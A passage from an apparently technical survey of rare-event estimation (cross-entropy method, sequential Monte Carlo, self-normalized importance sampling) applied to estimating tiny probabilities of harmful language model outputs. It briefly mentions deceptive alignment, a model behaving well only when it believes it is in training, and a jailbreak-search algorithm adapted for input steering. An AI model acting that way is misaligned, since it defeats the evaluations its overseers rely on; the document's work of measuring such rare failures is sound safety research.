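2. Set a temporary threshold that only the best-scoring fraction ρ of the draws reach. This elite fraction is typically between 1% and 10%. If the threshold exceeds γ, use γ instead.
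3. Refit the proposal by weighted maximum likelihood, with the elite draws in place of the hits.
4. If desired, smooth the update by averaging the refitted parameters with the old ones, giving the refitted ones a share α.
5. Return to step 1, unless the threshold has reached γ.
6. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and estimate μ from it by importance sampling.

De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a network of five links with random lengths, where the event is that the shortest path across the network has length at least 2. Over five rounds of 1,000 draws each, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimated probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws for the same precision and took 6,350 seconds instead of about three. The fitted proposal multiplied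 the average lengths of four links by between two and seven, but hardly changed the fifth, which had little effect on the event.

The staged approach requires a graded score. With a yes-or-no judge, the algorithm cannot rank the misses, and the five-grade classifier that Angell and colleagues use would allow only a few intermediate thresholds.

### A worked example with twenty coins

Suppose that 20 coins each land heads with probability 0.1, and the event is at least 10 heads. The binomial formula gives μ = 7.15 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal uses the same coins with a different probability of heads, q, shared by all 20. The table follows the algorithm with ρ = 10%, no smoothing, and exact averages instead of random samples. (Totals are whole numbers, so slightly more than 10% of draws reach each threshold.)

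| Round | q before | Threshold | Draws reaching it | q after refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 4 heads | 13.3% | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 7 heads | 13.4% | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 10 heads | 14.3% | 0.505 |

In round 2, for instance, the weights correct for drawing from coins with q = 0.222, so the weighted average is the average number of heads that the original coins produce when they reach 7 or more. This average is 7.20, and 7.20/20 = 0.360.

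With q = 0.505, the event occurs in 61% of draws. A draw with 10 heads has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and one with 11 heads has a weight of 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The relative variance of a single draw, V, is 3.7, so about 370 draws give a relative standard error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need 14 million.

### With and without weights

CEM is also used for optimization, to search for the output with the highest score. There, de Boer and colleagues fit each proposal to the elite draws without weights. The starting distribution is arbitrary, so the draws don't need to be corrected back to it. In estimation, the target distribution defines μ, so leaving out the weights changes what the method learns.

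In the coin example, the weighted version stays at q = 0.505 once it gets there, because the average number of heads among the original coins' hits does not depend on the current proposal. An unweighted refit at the same threshold uses the average among the current proposal's own hits, which is higher, so it would move q from 0.505 to 0.577 and raise it again every further round. An optimizer would also keep raising the threshold, and its proposal would approach one that always gives 20 heads.

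Suppose an evaluator stopped the unweighted optimization version at q = 0.9 and used the result as a proposal. Almost every draw would be a hit, but V would be about 126,000, only slightly below the 140,000 for plain sampling. Totals of exactly 10 heads make up 90% of μ, and this proposal produces them only about six times in a million draws. In about two-thirds of runs of 1,000 draws, every total would be at least 13, and the estimate would typically be more than a thousand times too low. The final importance weights keep the estimator unbiased, but they don't remove the high variance caused by fitting the proposal to the wrong distribution. An evaluator who trains a model on its most harmful outputs without weighting them is also using the unweighted version.

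### Why KL divergence, and what it leaves out

Minimizing the variance directly means minimizing the average of 1_E(y) p(y)/q(y) under the target distribution. For 20 coins with separate probabilities, 1/q(y) is a product of 20 factors, so the best setting for one coin depends on all the others. The logarithm in the KL objective turns this product into a sum, so the best setting for each coin has its own formula. In *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Chan and Kroese describe this separability as the main reason the KL problem is typically much easier to solve.

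The two criteria often lead to nearly the same proposal. In *A Comparison of Cross-Entropy and Variance Minimization Strategies*, Chan, Glynn and Kroese (2011) worked out the best parameters under each criterion for several sums of random variables and found that the two sets agreed in the limit of very rare events. They left open whether this holds in general.

A low divergence does not guarantee a low variance, although the reverse holds because D(q* ‖ q) is never more than ln(1 + V). Suppose one route accounts for 0.1% of μ, and a proposal that always produces the event takes that route with a probability of only 10⁻¹². The divergence is only 0.02, but V is about a million. On this route, the ratio of q* to q is a billion. The divergence multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, 20.7, by the route's 0.1% share, whereas the variance depends on the ratio itself. As in the normal example with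 two tails, a typical run gives an estimate that is only 0.1% too low. Botev, Kroese and Taimre, in *Generalized Cross-entropy Methods with Applications to Rare-event Simulation and Optimization*, propose fitting with the chi-square distance instead, which penalizes such ratios more heavily.

### How the fit goes wrong

Minimizing D(q* ‖ q) should keep the proposal from neglecting routes, since D is infinite if the proposal rules out any part of the event. But CEM has to estimate D from its own draws. Suppose it refits the proposal steered toward A in the two-route example, using 500 draws, and can assign any probabilities to A and B. In 1,999 cases out of 2,000, the draws include no B, and the refit sets q(A) to 1 and q(B) to 0. The original proposal was poor but met the support condition, and the refitted one violates it. Every later draw is then A with a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimate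 is still ten times too low, but its standard error is now exactly zero. In the remaining case, a single B with a weight of 90 outweighs about 250 draws of A, whose weights total 0.005, and the refit gives B 99.99% of the probability instead of the correct 90%.

Smoothing prevents parameters from reaching exactly 0 or 1, where they tend to stay. De Boer and colleagues found that α between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best in optimization. In this example, smoothing would keep B possible, but with α = 0.5, any round without B would still halve B's probability.

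Fitting many parameters causes similar trouble even when there is only one kind of event. Chan and Kroese estimated the probability of getting at least 30 heads from 50 coins that each land heads 10% of the time. They fitted a separate heads probability for each coin, using 10,000 draws per round. Most of the fitted probabilities fell between 0.56 and 0.66, close to the correct value of about 0.6. With 80 coins and at least 48 heads, they were far more scattered. Each fitted probability is the weighted share of draws in which that coin landed heads, so when a few draws carry most of the weight, it reflects how the coin happened to land in those few.

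As a result, the estimate for the 80 coins was far too low. Kroese and colleagues report a typical value of 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated relative error of 30%. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, more than five of the reported standard errors higher. They add that raising the fitting sample from 10,000 to 100,000 draws improves the result considerably. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes the extreme case for normally distributed proposals, in which the fitted covariance collapses to zero and the proposal shrinks to a point.

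Chan and Kroese draw the fitting sample approximately from q* itself, so the refit needs no weights. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a known hit and makes small random changes while staying inside the event. With this change, 10,000 fitting draws for the 80 coins gave a typical estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a 1% relative error. The chain must be able to move between the routes to the event, which is easy when the coins all play the same role but may be hard in other problems.

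Another remedy is to fit fewer parameters. Rubinstein and Glynn (2009), in *How to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality of Likelihood Ratios*, introduced a screening method that changes only the parameters with a substantial effect on the event and leaves the rest at their original values. The full family always contains a proposal at least as good as the best one in the smaller family, but as Chan and colleagues point out, the smaller family can perform better in practice because its parameters are easier to estimate. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, keep all the parameters but add a prior, which pulls them away from extreme values when the sample is small.

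*Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes* (Beh, Shadmi and Simatos, 2023) proves a more optimistic result for normal distributions. To prevent weight degeneracy, the fitting sample need only grow as a power of the dimension, not exponentially. The proof assumes that the event's probability stays above a fixed positive value as the dimension grows, so it does not cover events that become ever rarer. The paper's discussion also points to an exponent of at least 8, and in 100 dimensions 100⁸ is 10¹⁶. A sample size that grows this fast is sufficient and may be far larger than necessary, but the result offers little help in planning a real run.

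The family itself can be too narrow. Take the 20 coins again, and let the event be that the first ten all land heads or the last ten do. Its probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, half from each route. Among proposals that flip the coins independently, the one with the smallest KL divergence gives every coin a 55% chance of heads. It produces the event only 0.5% of the time and has a V of about 78,000. That is far better than plain sampling, but an equal mixture of two proposals, one for each route, would have almost no variance. A real run may not even find the 55% proposal. If the elite draws in an early round come mostly from one route, the refit steers toward it and the other route may become too rare to appear, in which case the estimate settles at half of μ.

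Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, compare this failure to an optimizer getting stuck in a local optimum. The method may also lose a route whose outputs score poorly until they are very close to the event, because none of them pass the early thresholds. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) examines an event with three separate regions, where the score changes abruptly near the third. The fitting rounds easily miss that region, which biases the estimate. The paper's remedy includes a proposal with heavier tails, which explores more widely.

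Mixtures are the obvious choice when there are multiple routes, but they have more parameters to fit and still need draws from every route. In engineering tests with normal distributions, *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* found that a single component outperformed a mixture, and that neither suited problems with many dimensions.

Despite these difficulties, researchers have applied the method to language models. Angell and colleagues choose steering settings by cross-entropy, and Yang and colleagues tested CEM at very low probabilities.

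### Why the estimate needs a fresh sample

By the last round the evaluator has thousands of draws, many of them hits. Using the final proposal's probabilities to estimate μ from these draws gives an estimate that is biased low, because fitting that proposal raised q(y) on these same outputs and made their weights p(y)/q(y) too small.

Suppose the event consists of 1,000 equally likely outputs, and the fitting sample contains 20 of them. The refit gives those 20 a combined probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% over the other 980. Each of the 20 has a weight of 0.022μ, so an estimate that reuses them is too low by a factor of 45. Because their weights are all equal, the ESS is at its maximum and the standard error is zero.

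In a fresh sample from the same proposal, about 10% of outputs are unseen, and each of these has a weight of 9.8μ. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.022μ + 0.1 × 9.8μ = μ. V is 8.6, so the true relative standard error with 1,000 fresh draws is about 9%.

Once fitting ends, the proposal is fixed, and importance sampling with new draws is unbiased for any fixed proposal that meets the support condition. This holds however badly the fit went, so the average over all possible fits is still μ. The evaluator must not use the new draws to decide which proposal to keep or when to stop, since that would make them part of the fitting. New draws also don't improve coverage, because if the fit has lost a route, they will usually miss it too.

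Fitting can often use fewer draws than the final estimate. Kroese and colleagues suggest numbers such as 1,000 per round and 100,000 at the end. Discarding the fitting draws can still seem wasteful when each one takes a lot of compute, and *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) describes a scheme that reuses the draws from every round. Reuse need not introduce bias if the number of rounds is fixed in advance and each draw is weighted using the proposal that generated it, because that proposal was already determined by earlier rounds. This guarantee does not apply if the weights involve a proposal fitted to the same draws.

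## Guided decoding and the bias of self-normalized estimates, 2023 to 2025

Guided decoding steers each output as the model generates it, whereas the cross-entropy method finishes adjusting the proposal before the final sample begins. Researchers developed guided decoding mainly to make models produce valid code or follow a required format. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups recast it as sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. When the requirement is a rare event, that constant is μ.

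### A target known up to a constant

A potential function Φ gives every output a score of zero or more. It could be 1 for code that runs and 0 for code that doesn't, or it could be a number from a model that grades text. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the aim of guided decoding as sampling from

π(y) = p(y) Φ(y)/Z, where Z = Σ p(y) Φ(y).

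The numerator is easy to compute for any given output, but Z is a sum over all outputs. If Φ is the event indicator, then π is the zero-variance proposal q*, and Z is μ. Loula and colleagues point out that in this case Z is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, which draws from the target model and discards every output that scores zero. One accepted output takes 1/Z draws on average.

### Why masking is not conditioning

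The usual shortcut is masking. Before drawing each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. All outputs then obey the rule, but they appear in the wrong proportions.

Suppose a model writes exactly three tokens, and a rule requires the third to be "here". The rule excludes no tokens at the first two steps, so masking doesn't change the model's probabilities there, and at the third step it forces the model to write "here".

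| First two tokens | Probability, with or without masking | Chance that "here" follows | Share of outputs after conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, sorry | 60% | 0.1% | 6% |
| No, but | 20% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Yes, but | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Yes, and | 10% | 6% | 60% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products, μ = 0.01. Masked outputs start with "No" 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the target model's own outputs that end with "here".

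A softer intervention has the same weakness. Adding 3 to the logit of "here" at the third step produces the event in 12% of outputs, and about 30% of those hits start with "No". Perfect steering would have to act at the first step, making "Yes" four times as likely and "No" a quarter as likely, because starting with "Yes" raises the probability of the event two tokens later and starting with "No" lowers it.

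Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem on real text in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. Masking let the model begin words such as "mortgage" and "inflation", because the first fragment of each was short enough, but then left it no natural way to finish them.

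Importance weights correct the proportions. The weight of a masked output is the product of the total probabilities that the target model gave to the allowed tokens at each step. In the example, this product is the chance that "here" follows, and its average over masked outputs is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.01, which is μ. The relative variance of a single draw, V, is 3.1, compared with 99 for plain sampling, so masking is a reasonably good proposal here if the evaluator applies the weights.

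Searching for the most probable output that obeys the rule would not recover the right proportions either. Lew and colleagues found that a thorough search for the likeliest continuation of "The Fed says" returned the single word "no", which had a log-probability of −11.74, or about 8 in a million. Longer continuations were far more likely as a group, but their probability was spread over a vast number of different texts.

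### Particles and resampling

With masking, the evaluator learns the weight of an output only after the model has finished writing it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the weights along the way. It keeps K partial outputs, known as particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
2. Multiply its weight by an incremental weight for that token.
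3. Resample: draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with chances proportional to their weights, then give them all equal weight. This copies promising prefixes and drops poor ones.

The second step requires a score ψ for unfinished text. The incremental weight is

[p(token | prefix)/q(token | prefix)] × [ψ(prefix + token)/ψ(prefix)],

where ψ is 1 for the empty prefix and Φ(y) for a complete output. Multiplied over a whole output, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving p(y)Φ(y)/q(y), the ordinary importance weight. The scores therefore affect which prefixes survive but not the average of the final estimate, which is

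Ẑ = the product over all steps of the average incremental weight at that step.

This is an unbiased estimate of Z for any scores, however poor, provided that neither they nor the proposal rule out a prefix that can still lead to a positive Φ. (The formula assumes resampling at every step. With less frequent resampling, each average is over the product of the incremental weights since the last one.)

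Lew and colleagues built a programming library, LLaMPPL, in which users state such tasks as short programs. Their version extends each particle in several ways and then selects distinct ones, so that identical copies don't fill the collection. It also stores and reuses the model's computations for shared prefixes. Loula and colleagues divide the requirements by how long they take to check. Grammar rules are fast enough to check against every possible next token, so they use these in the mask. They apply slower checks, such as running an unfinished program on a test case, only to the token drawn, and use the results in the weights. They resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles.

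They tested this on four tasks, mostly with ten particles. Compared with importance sampling using the same masks and checks, resampling raised the drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.404 to 0.577 and accuracy at writing formal planning goals from 26% to 42%. It made little difference on database queries (61.8% against 62.0%). In three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling. The weight correction for masking had smaller effects, raising accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% when grammar was the only requirement and making no significant difference to planning goals.

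These scores measure output quality, but an evaluator needs an accurate estimate of Z. The closest evidence in the study is a comparison of how far each method's samples were from π, on one problem per task. Resampling brought the samples significantly closer in two of the four tasks.

### Learned twist functions

A grammar checker can evaluate a partial program, but a harmfulness judge may not give a useful score until the answer is complete. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to supply the missing scores for partial answers, which they call twist functions. The ideal twist function for a rare event is g, the probability that a prefix leads to the event. The same function defines the zero-variance proposal.

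In the three-token example, the ideal twists after one token are 0.0025 for "No" and 0.04 for "Yes". Suppose we have 100 particles and, for simplicity, every count equals its average. Sampling the first token from the target model gives 80 "No" and 20 "Yes". The average incremental weight is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.01, and resampling changes the counts to 20 "No" and 80 "Yes", the correct proportions. After the second token, the average incremental weight is 1, and resampling produces 6, 14, 20 and 60 particles with the four prefixes in the table.

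The prefixes are now perfect, but if the target model also writes the third token, only about four of the 100 particles end with "here", because resampling copies good prefixes without adding the rare token to them. Using the twists in the proposal as well fixes this. The proposal then chooses each token with probability proportional to p(token | prefix) × ψ(prefix + token), so every particle ends with "here", the last average is exactly 1, and the estimate is 0.01 × 1 × 1 = μ.

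Zhao and colleagues saw the same difference with a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories. Their event was a story that a classifier rates as toxic with more than 99% confidence. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found none. SMC with learned twists, still drawing tokens from the unmodified model, estimated Z closely with enough particles. When the proposal also used the twists, a close estimate took orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling no longer made any visible difference.

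The training method, contrastive twist learning, minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution of event prefixes to the one the twists imply, summed over all prefix lengths. Each update raises the twist on prefixes of event outputs and lowers it on prefixes the current twists already favor. The event outputs come from rejection sampling or, if that is too slow, from weighted samples of the current sampler. Yang and colleagues object that this makes training itself a rare-event problem when Φ is a yes-or-no indicator, because a sampler that has never produced the event provides no examples of it to train on. Plain sampling could still reach the event in the story experiment, but could not at a probability of 10⁻⁹.

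Zhao and colleagues also measured D, the KL divergence in the exp(D) rule for sample size. In a toxic-story task that used the classifier's probability as Φ instead of a cutoff, D was 1.07 for contrastive twists and 1.32 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. The gap was much wider in a task where the model had to write 15 tokens leading into ten given ones. D averaged 14.1 there for PPO, 8.9 for contrastive twists and 4.9 for a method that minimizes D itself, as the cross-entropy method does. The corresponding values of exp(D) are about 1.3 million, 7,000 and 130. This task was unusually favorable to learning, because exact training samples were easy to produce by having the model write 25 tokens and treating the last ten as the given ones.

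### How resampling loses routes

Poor twists leave the estimate unbiased but can still make most runs inaccurate. Suppose the twist for "No" in the example is 100 times too low, and everything else is ideal. "No" prefixes then carry 0.25% of the weight after the first step, and 78% of runs with 100 particles lose all of them. Those runs give 0.008 instead of 0.01. In the other 22%, a surviving "No" particle later receives a weight 100 times too large for its prefix, which brings the average over all runs back to μ. If most event outputs started with "No", the same mistake would make the estimates from most runs far too low.

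Repeated resampling also reduces variety when the scores are uninformative. Drawing 100 particles with replacement from 100 equally weighted ones leaves about 63 distinct particles. After 50 rounds, all 100 particles descend from about four of the originals, so they share most of their early text and cover few of the ways the event can occur.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tried a twisted sampler on ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, each defined as the appearance of a particular token. Instead of training twists, they sampled 20 two-token continuations of each prefix and scored the prefix by the average log-probability of the wanted token along them. The method averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain sampling, and they dropped it from their main comparison. They report that resampling had concentrated the particles on a few high-scoring prefixes, leaving little diversity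 in the text that followed.

The result is stronger evidence against that substitute score than against learned twists, which the paper did not test. A prefix can make the wanted token unusually likely within two steps without being one that the target model usually passes through to reach that token over a whole output. The score is also a log-probability, while the ideal twist is a probability, and the scale determines how strongly resampling favors the highest-scoring prefixes.

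### Bounds on the normalizing constant

Since Ẑ is never negative and averages Z, it can exceed 10Z in at most 10% of runs. Nothing comparable limits how often it falls far below Z. Taking logarithms makes this one-sidedness useful. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so over many runs

average of ln Ẑ ≤ ln Z.

When two samplers have the same target, the one with the higher average ln Ẑ therefore has the tighter bound. Lew and colleagues used this to compare two proposals for writing text that fits two prompts at once. They found that choosing tokens by both prompts was better than choosing them by one and correcting for the other.

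Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from π. They plant it among the K particles, make sure that resampling always keeps at least one copy, and compute Ẑ as before. The probability of any particular planted run is Ẑ/Z times its probability in ordinary sampling. The average of ln(Ẑ/Z) over planted runs is therefore a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, and so

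average of ln Ẑ over planted runs ≥ ln Z.

The two bounds close in on ln Z as K grows.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds can reveal a missing route. In the earlier example with routes A and B, μ is 10⁻⁴ and the steered proposal almost never produces B, so nearly all ordinary runs of 500 draws give 10⁻⁵. An exact sample from q* is B nine times in ten. Planting B, with its weight of 90, raises the estimate to 0.18, while planting A leaves it near 10⁻⁵. Averaging the logarithm of the estimate over exact samples and exponentiating gives an upper bound of about 0.07. The lower bound is 10⁻⁵, so the interval spans almost four orders of magnitude, even though the ordinary runs agree to within a few percent.

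The planted sample has to be exact. If the evaluator used a hit from the steered model instead, it would almost certainly be A, and the two "bounds" would give the same wrong answer. Rejection sampling takes 1/μ draws on average to produce an exact sample, about as many as a rough plain estimate of μ. The upper bound is therefore most useful for testing a method on moderately rare events before applying it to rarer ones, where the check would take too many draws.

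### The self-normalized estimator

SMC's estimate of Z is unbiased, but researchers in guided decoding often want an average over π, such as the share of accepted programs that pass a test. For that they divide by the sum of the weights. Applied to the probability of an event, with Φ now the event indicator, the self-normalized estimator is

μ̃ = Σ w(y) Φ(y) / Σ w(y),

where both sums run over all N draws from q. If p or q is known only up to a constant, every weight is wrong by the same factor, and the factor cancels. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, note that self-normalization can also reduce the spread of the estimates but introduces bias.

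To find the bias, write A for the average of wΦ and B for the average of w. When p and q are both exact, A has mean μ and B has mean 1. For B close to 1, 1/B is approximately 1 − (B − 1) + (B − 1)², so

average of A/B ≈ μ − Cov(A, B) + μ Var(B).

The covariance is (E[w²Φ] − μ)/N and the variance is (E[w²] − 1)/N, with both expectations taken over draws from q. Substituting them gives the leading bias,

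(μ E[w²] − E[w²Φ])/N.

For plain sampling, every weight is 1 and the two terms cancel. Steering toward a rare event usually makes the bias positive. The proposal produces fewer misses than the target model, so each miss has a large weight, and E[w²] grows much faster than E[w²Φ].

The variance follows from A/B − μ = (A − μB)/B. For large N the denominator is close to 1, and the numerator is an average of terms w(Φ − μ), each with mean zero. The variance of μ̃ is therefore approximately

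E[w²(Φ − μ)²]/N.

No proposal can make this zero. An average of squares is at least the square of the average. The average of w|Φ − μ| over draws from q equals the average of |Φ − μ| under p, which is 2μ(1 − μ). The relative standard error of the self-normalized estimator is therefore at least 2(1 − μ)/√N, or about 2/√N for a rare event. Reaching 10% takes at least about 400 draws, while the ordinary estimator could in principle need only one.

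The proposal that attains this minimum is proportional to p(y)|Φ(y) − μ| and produces the event exactly half the time. The self-normalized estimator compares the total weight of hits with that of misses, so it needs a good sample of both. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) notes that a proposal near the optimum can do better than drawing from the target itself, which it calls ideal Monte Carlo, but that the optimum depends on the use. The two estimators here have different optimal proposals.

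### A proposal that is too good

Suppose a proposal produces the event with probability r and preserves the target model's relative probabilities within the hits and within the misses. Each hit then has weight μ/r and each miss has weight (1 − μ)/(1 − r). For a small μ and 500 draws, the formulas give these errors relative to μ.

| Event rate r | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, self-normalized | Leading bias, self-normalized | Runs with no miss |
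| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.5% | 8.9% | +0.4% | practically none |
| 90% | 1.5% | 15% | +2% | practically none |
| 99% | 0.45% | 45% | +20% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 141% | +200% | 61% |

The ordinary estimator improves with each row of the table, while the self-normalized one gets worse. The self-normalized estimator's formulas no longer hold in the last row, because they assume a sample with many misses and a run of 500 draws now contains 0.5 misses on average. In 61% of runs every draw is a hit, so the numerator and denominator are the same sum and the estimate is 1, which would mean the event is certain. In another 30% there is one miss, with a weight of about 1,000, and the estimate is half of μ. With two misses it is a quarter of μ. The ordinary estimator, computed from the same draws, is within about 0.1% of μ in nine runs out of ten.

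The bias formula already fails at 99%. If μ is 10⁻⁶, the formula predicts an average estimate 20% above μ, but the 0.7% of runs that return 1 raise the average to more than 6,000 times μ. The expansion relies on B staying near 1, and in a run with no misses B is about 10⁻⁶.

That is also the clearest sign of the problem. The true average of the weights is known to be exactly 1. Self-normalization replaces this known value with an estimate, and a good proposal for rare events gives a poor estimate because it avoids the ordinary outputs that make up nearly all of the target model's probability. The ordinary estimator does not require the proposal to cover those outputs, but the self-normalized one requires it to cover everything the target model can write, so it suffers from weight degeneracy among the misses as well as the hits.

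### When to divide by the sum of the weights

An evaluator who can run both the target model and the steered one knows p(y) and q(y) exactly, so they don't need self-normalization to estimate μ. Yang and colleagues therefore divide by N.

Self-normalization is needed in some situations, such as when the target is a model's distribution reweighted by a score for the whole output, which leaves an unknown constant. The probability of drawing an output may also be too hard to compute. Lew and colleagues mention a proposal that reasons in hidden text before choosing a token, so the exact probability of a token is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. They suggest using an unbiased approximation of the importance weight instead. The probability of a single output selected from an SMC run is similarly hard to compute because it depends on all the particle collections that could have led to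 that output, but the same run provides Ẑ, which needs no self-normalization.

Estimating a property of the outputs within the event also requires self-normalization, even when every token probability is exact. One example is the share of harmful answers that contain a disclaimer. This share is an average over q*, whose normalizing constant is the unknown μ, so the natural estimate is the total weight of hits with a disclaimer divided by the total weight of all hits. Misses add nothing to either sum, so a proposal that always produces the event causes no problem here.

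If the normalizing constant is unknown and the goal is to estimate μ itself, a defensive mixture helps because it guarantees a supply of misses. Drawing 10% of samples from the target would move the proposal in the last row of the table to roughly the 90% row, where the standard error is 15%.

### Reducing the bias

Cardoso and colleagues' method, BR-SNIS, reduces the bias without drawing more samples or increasing the variance by rearranging the existing draws into a chain. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) describes the underlying algorithm, which starts with one draw, adds it to a fresh batch from the proposal, selects one member of the combined batch with probability proportional to its weight, and carries that member into the next round. Each round produces a self-normalized average, and the final estimate is the mean of these averages, excluding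 the early rounds. According to the same paper, the bias falls exponentially with the number of rounds discarded.

The 99.9% proposal remains unreliable even after the bias is removed. Suppose each round contains 500 outputs, including the one carried over from the previous round. Once a miss has entered the chain, its weight is so large that the chain practically never returns to a hit, so every later round contains at least one miss. The estimates from these rounds average 0.39μ. The missing 0.61μ comes from rounds in which the carried output is a hit and no fresh miss appears, when the estimate is 1. In the long run, about 0.61μ of all rounds are of this kind, so for μ = 10⁻⁶ the evaluator would expect to wait more than a million rounds for one. Although the corrected estimator is right on average, its result will therefore be about 60% too low in any run of practical length.

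The two sums can also come from separate draws. One proposal, aimed at the event, supplies the numerator A, and another, close to the target distribution as a whole, supplies the denominator B. With independent samples the covariance term disappears. The remaining bias is always upward, because the average of 1/B is at least 1 divided by the average of B, and its leading term is μV_B/N_B, where V_B is the relative variance of a single denominator draw and N_B the number of such draws. The relative variance of the ratio is approximately

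V_A/N_A + V_B/N_B,

with V_A and N_A defined in the same way for the numerator. Each proposal can now suit its own task, so both terms can in principle approach zero and the 2/√N floor no longer applies. For a language model with exact token probabilities, the denominator is known to be 1 and needs no draws at all, which leaves the ordinary estimator.

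## First estimates of rare language model behavior, 2024 to 2025

In guided decoding, Z was mostly a by-product of generating good text, but safety researchers wanted the small probability itself. Their first studies mainly estimated it over the inputs a model can receive, rather than over the outputs it can write for one input.

According to Jones and colleagues, earlier work on rare failures dealt with image classifiers and self-driving cars. In September 2024, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, took up rare failures in advanced AI in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, using the example of an engineering assistant that might cause a catastrophe. Its researchers were dissatisfied with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the failures that red teaming finds. They were especially worried about deceptive alignment, where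 a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the question experimentally with small transformers that always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. They estimated the probability μ that the model's next token is a particular token t when the input x comes from a formally specified distribution p(x). This probability is the sum of p(x) over all inputs that lead to t.

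In all eight input distributions, the token at each position was independent of the others. One distribution produced strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random fragments in capital letters. Independence makes p(x) a simple product of token probabilities, but it makes the inputs unlike what a user would send.

### Steering the inputs

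Wu and Hilton tried two importance samplers, which steer the input distribution and leave the model unchanged. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token v at each position i separately:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

The score sᵢ(v) estimates how much placing v at position i would raise the logit of t. It is a linear approximation computed from the gradient and averaged over inputs drawn from q. A smaller value of the constant T makes the steering stronger. The method is exponential tilting with a separate tilt at each position.

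Tilting each token's distribution separately cannot represent interactions between tokens. Suppose the logit of t is high only when the last two characters of a hexadecimal string match. All 16 characters then have the same average score, so the tilt changes nothing. If sampling noise favored one character, strong steering could settle on a single pair such as "aa" and rarely sample the other 15. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) warned against this kind of concentration on a tiny subset of the triggering inputs.

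Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the logit of t. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x) in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts. The importance weight is Z exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the unknown constant that normalizes q, so Z has to be estimated too.

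### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how much of that distribution lies where t would have the highest logit. They don't need to find an input that triggers the event.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simple baseline, measures how far the logit of t falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to estimate the probability that t has the highest logit. Hilton explained that such fits were poor in the tails because the bulk of the data provides little information about them.

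Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It takes the activations just before the layer that produces the logits and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part a, along one direction chosen for its effect on t, and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, each a can be combined with every b, so n inputs provide n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make t the top token. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to give nonzero estimates for probabilities near 10⁻⁹, and sorting makes it unnecessary to check them one by one.

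QLD's weak point is its assumption that a and b are independent, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose the model outputs t only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 1,000. QLD would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶. The true probability could be as high as 10⁻³ if the same inputs make both parts extreme, and it is zero if no input does.

### How the methods compared

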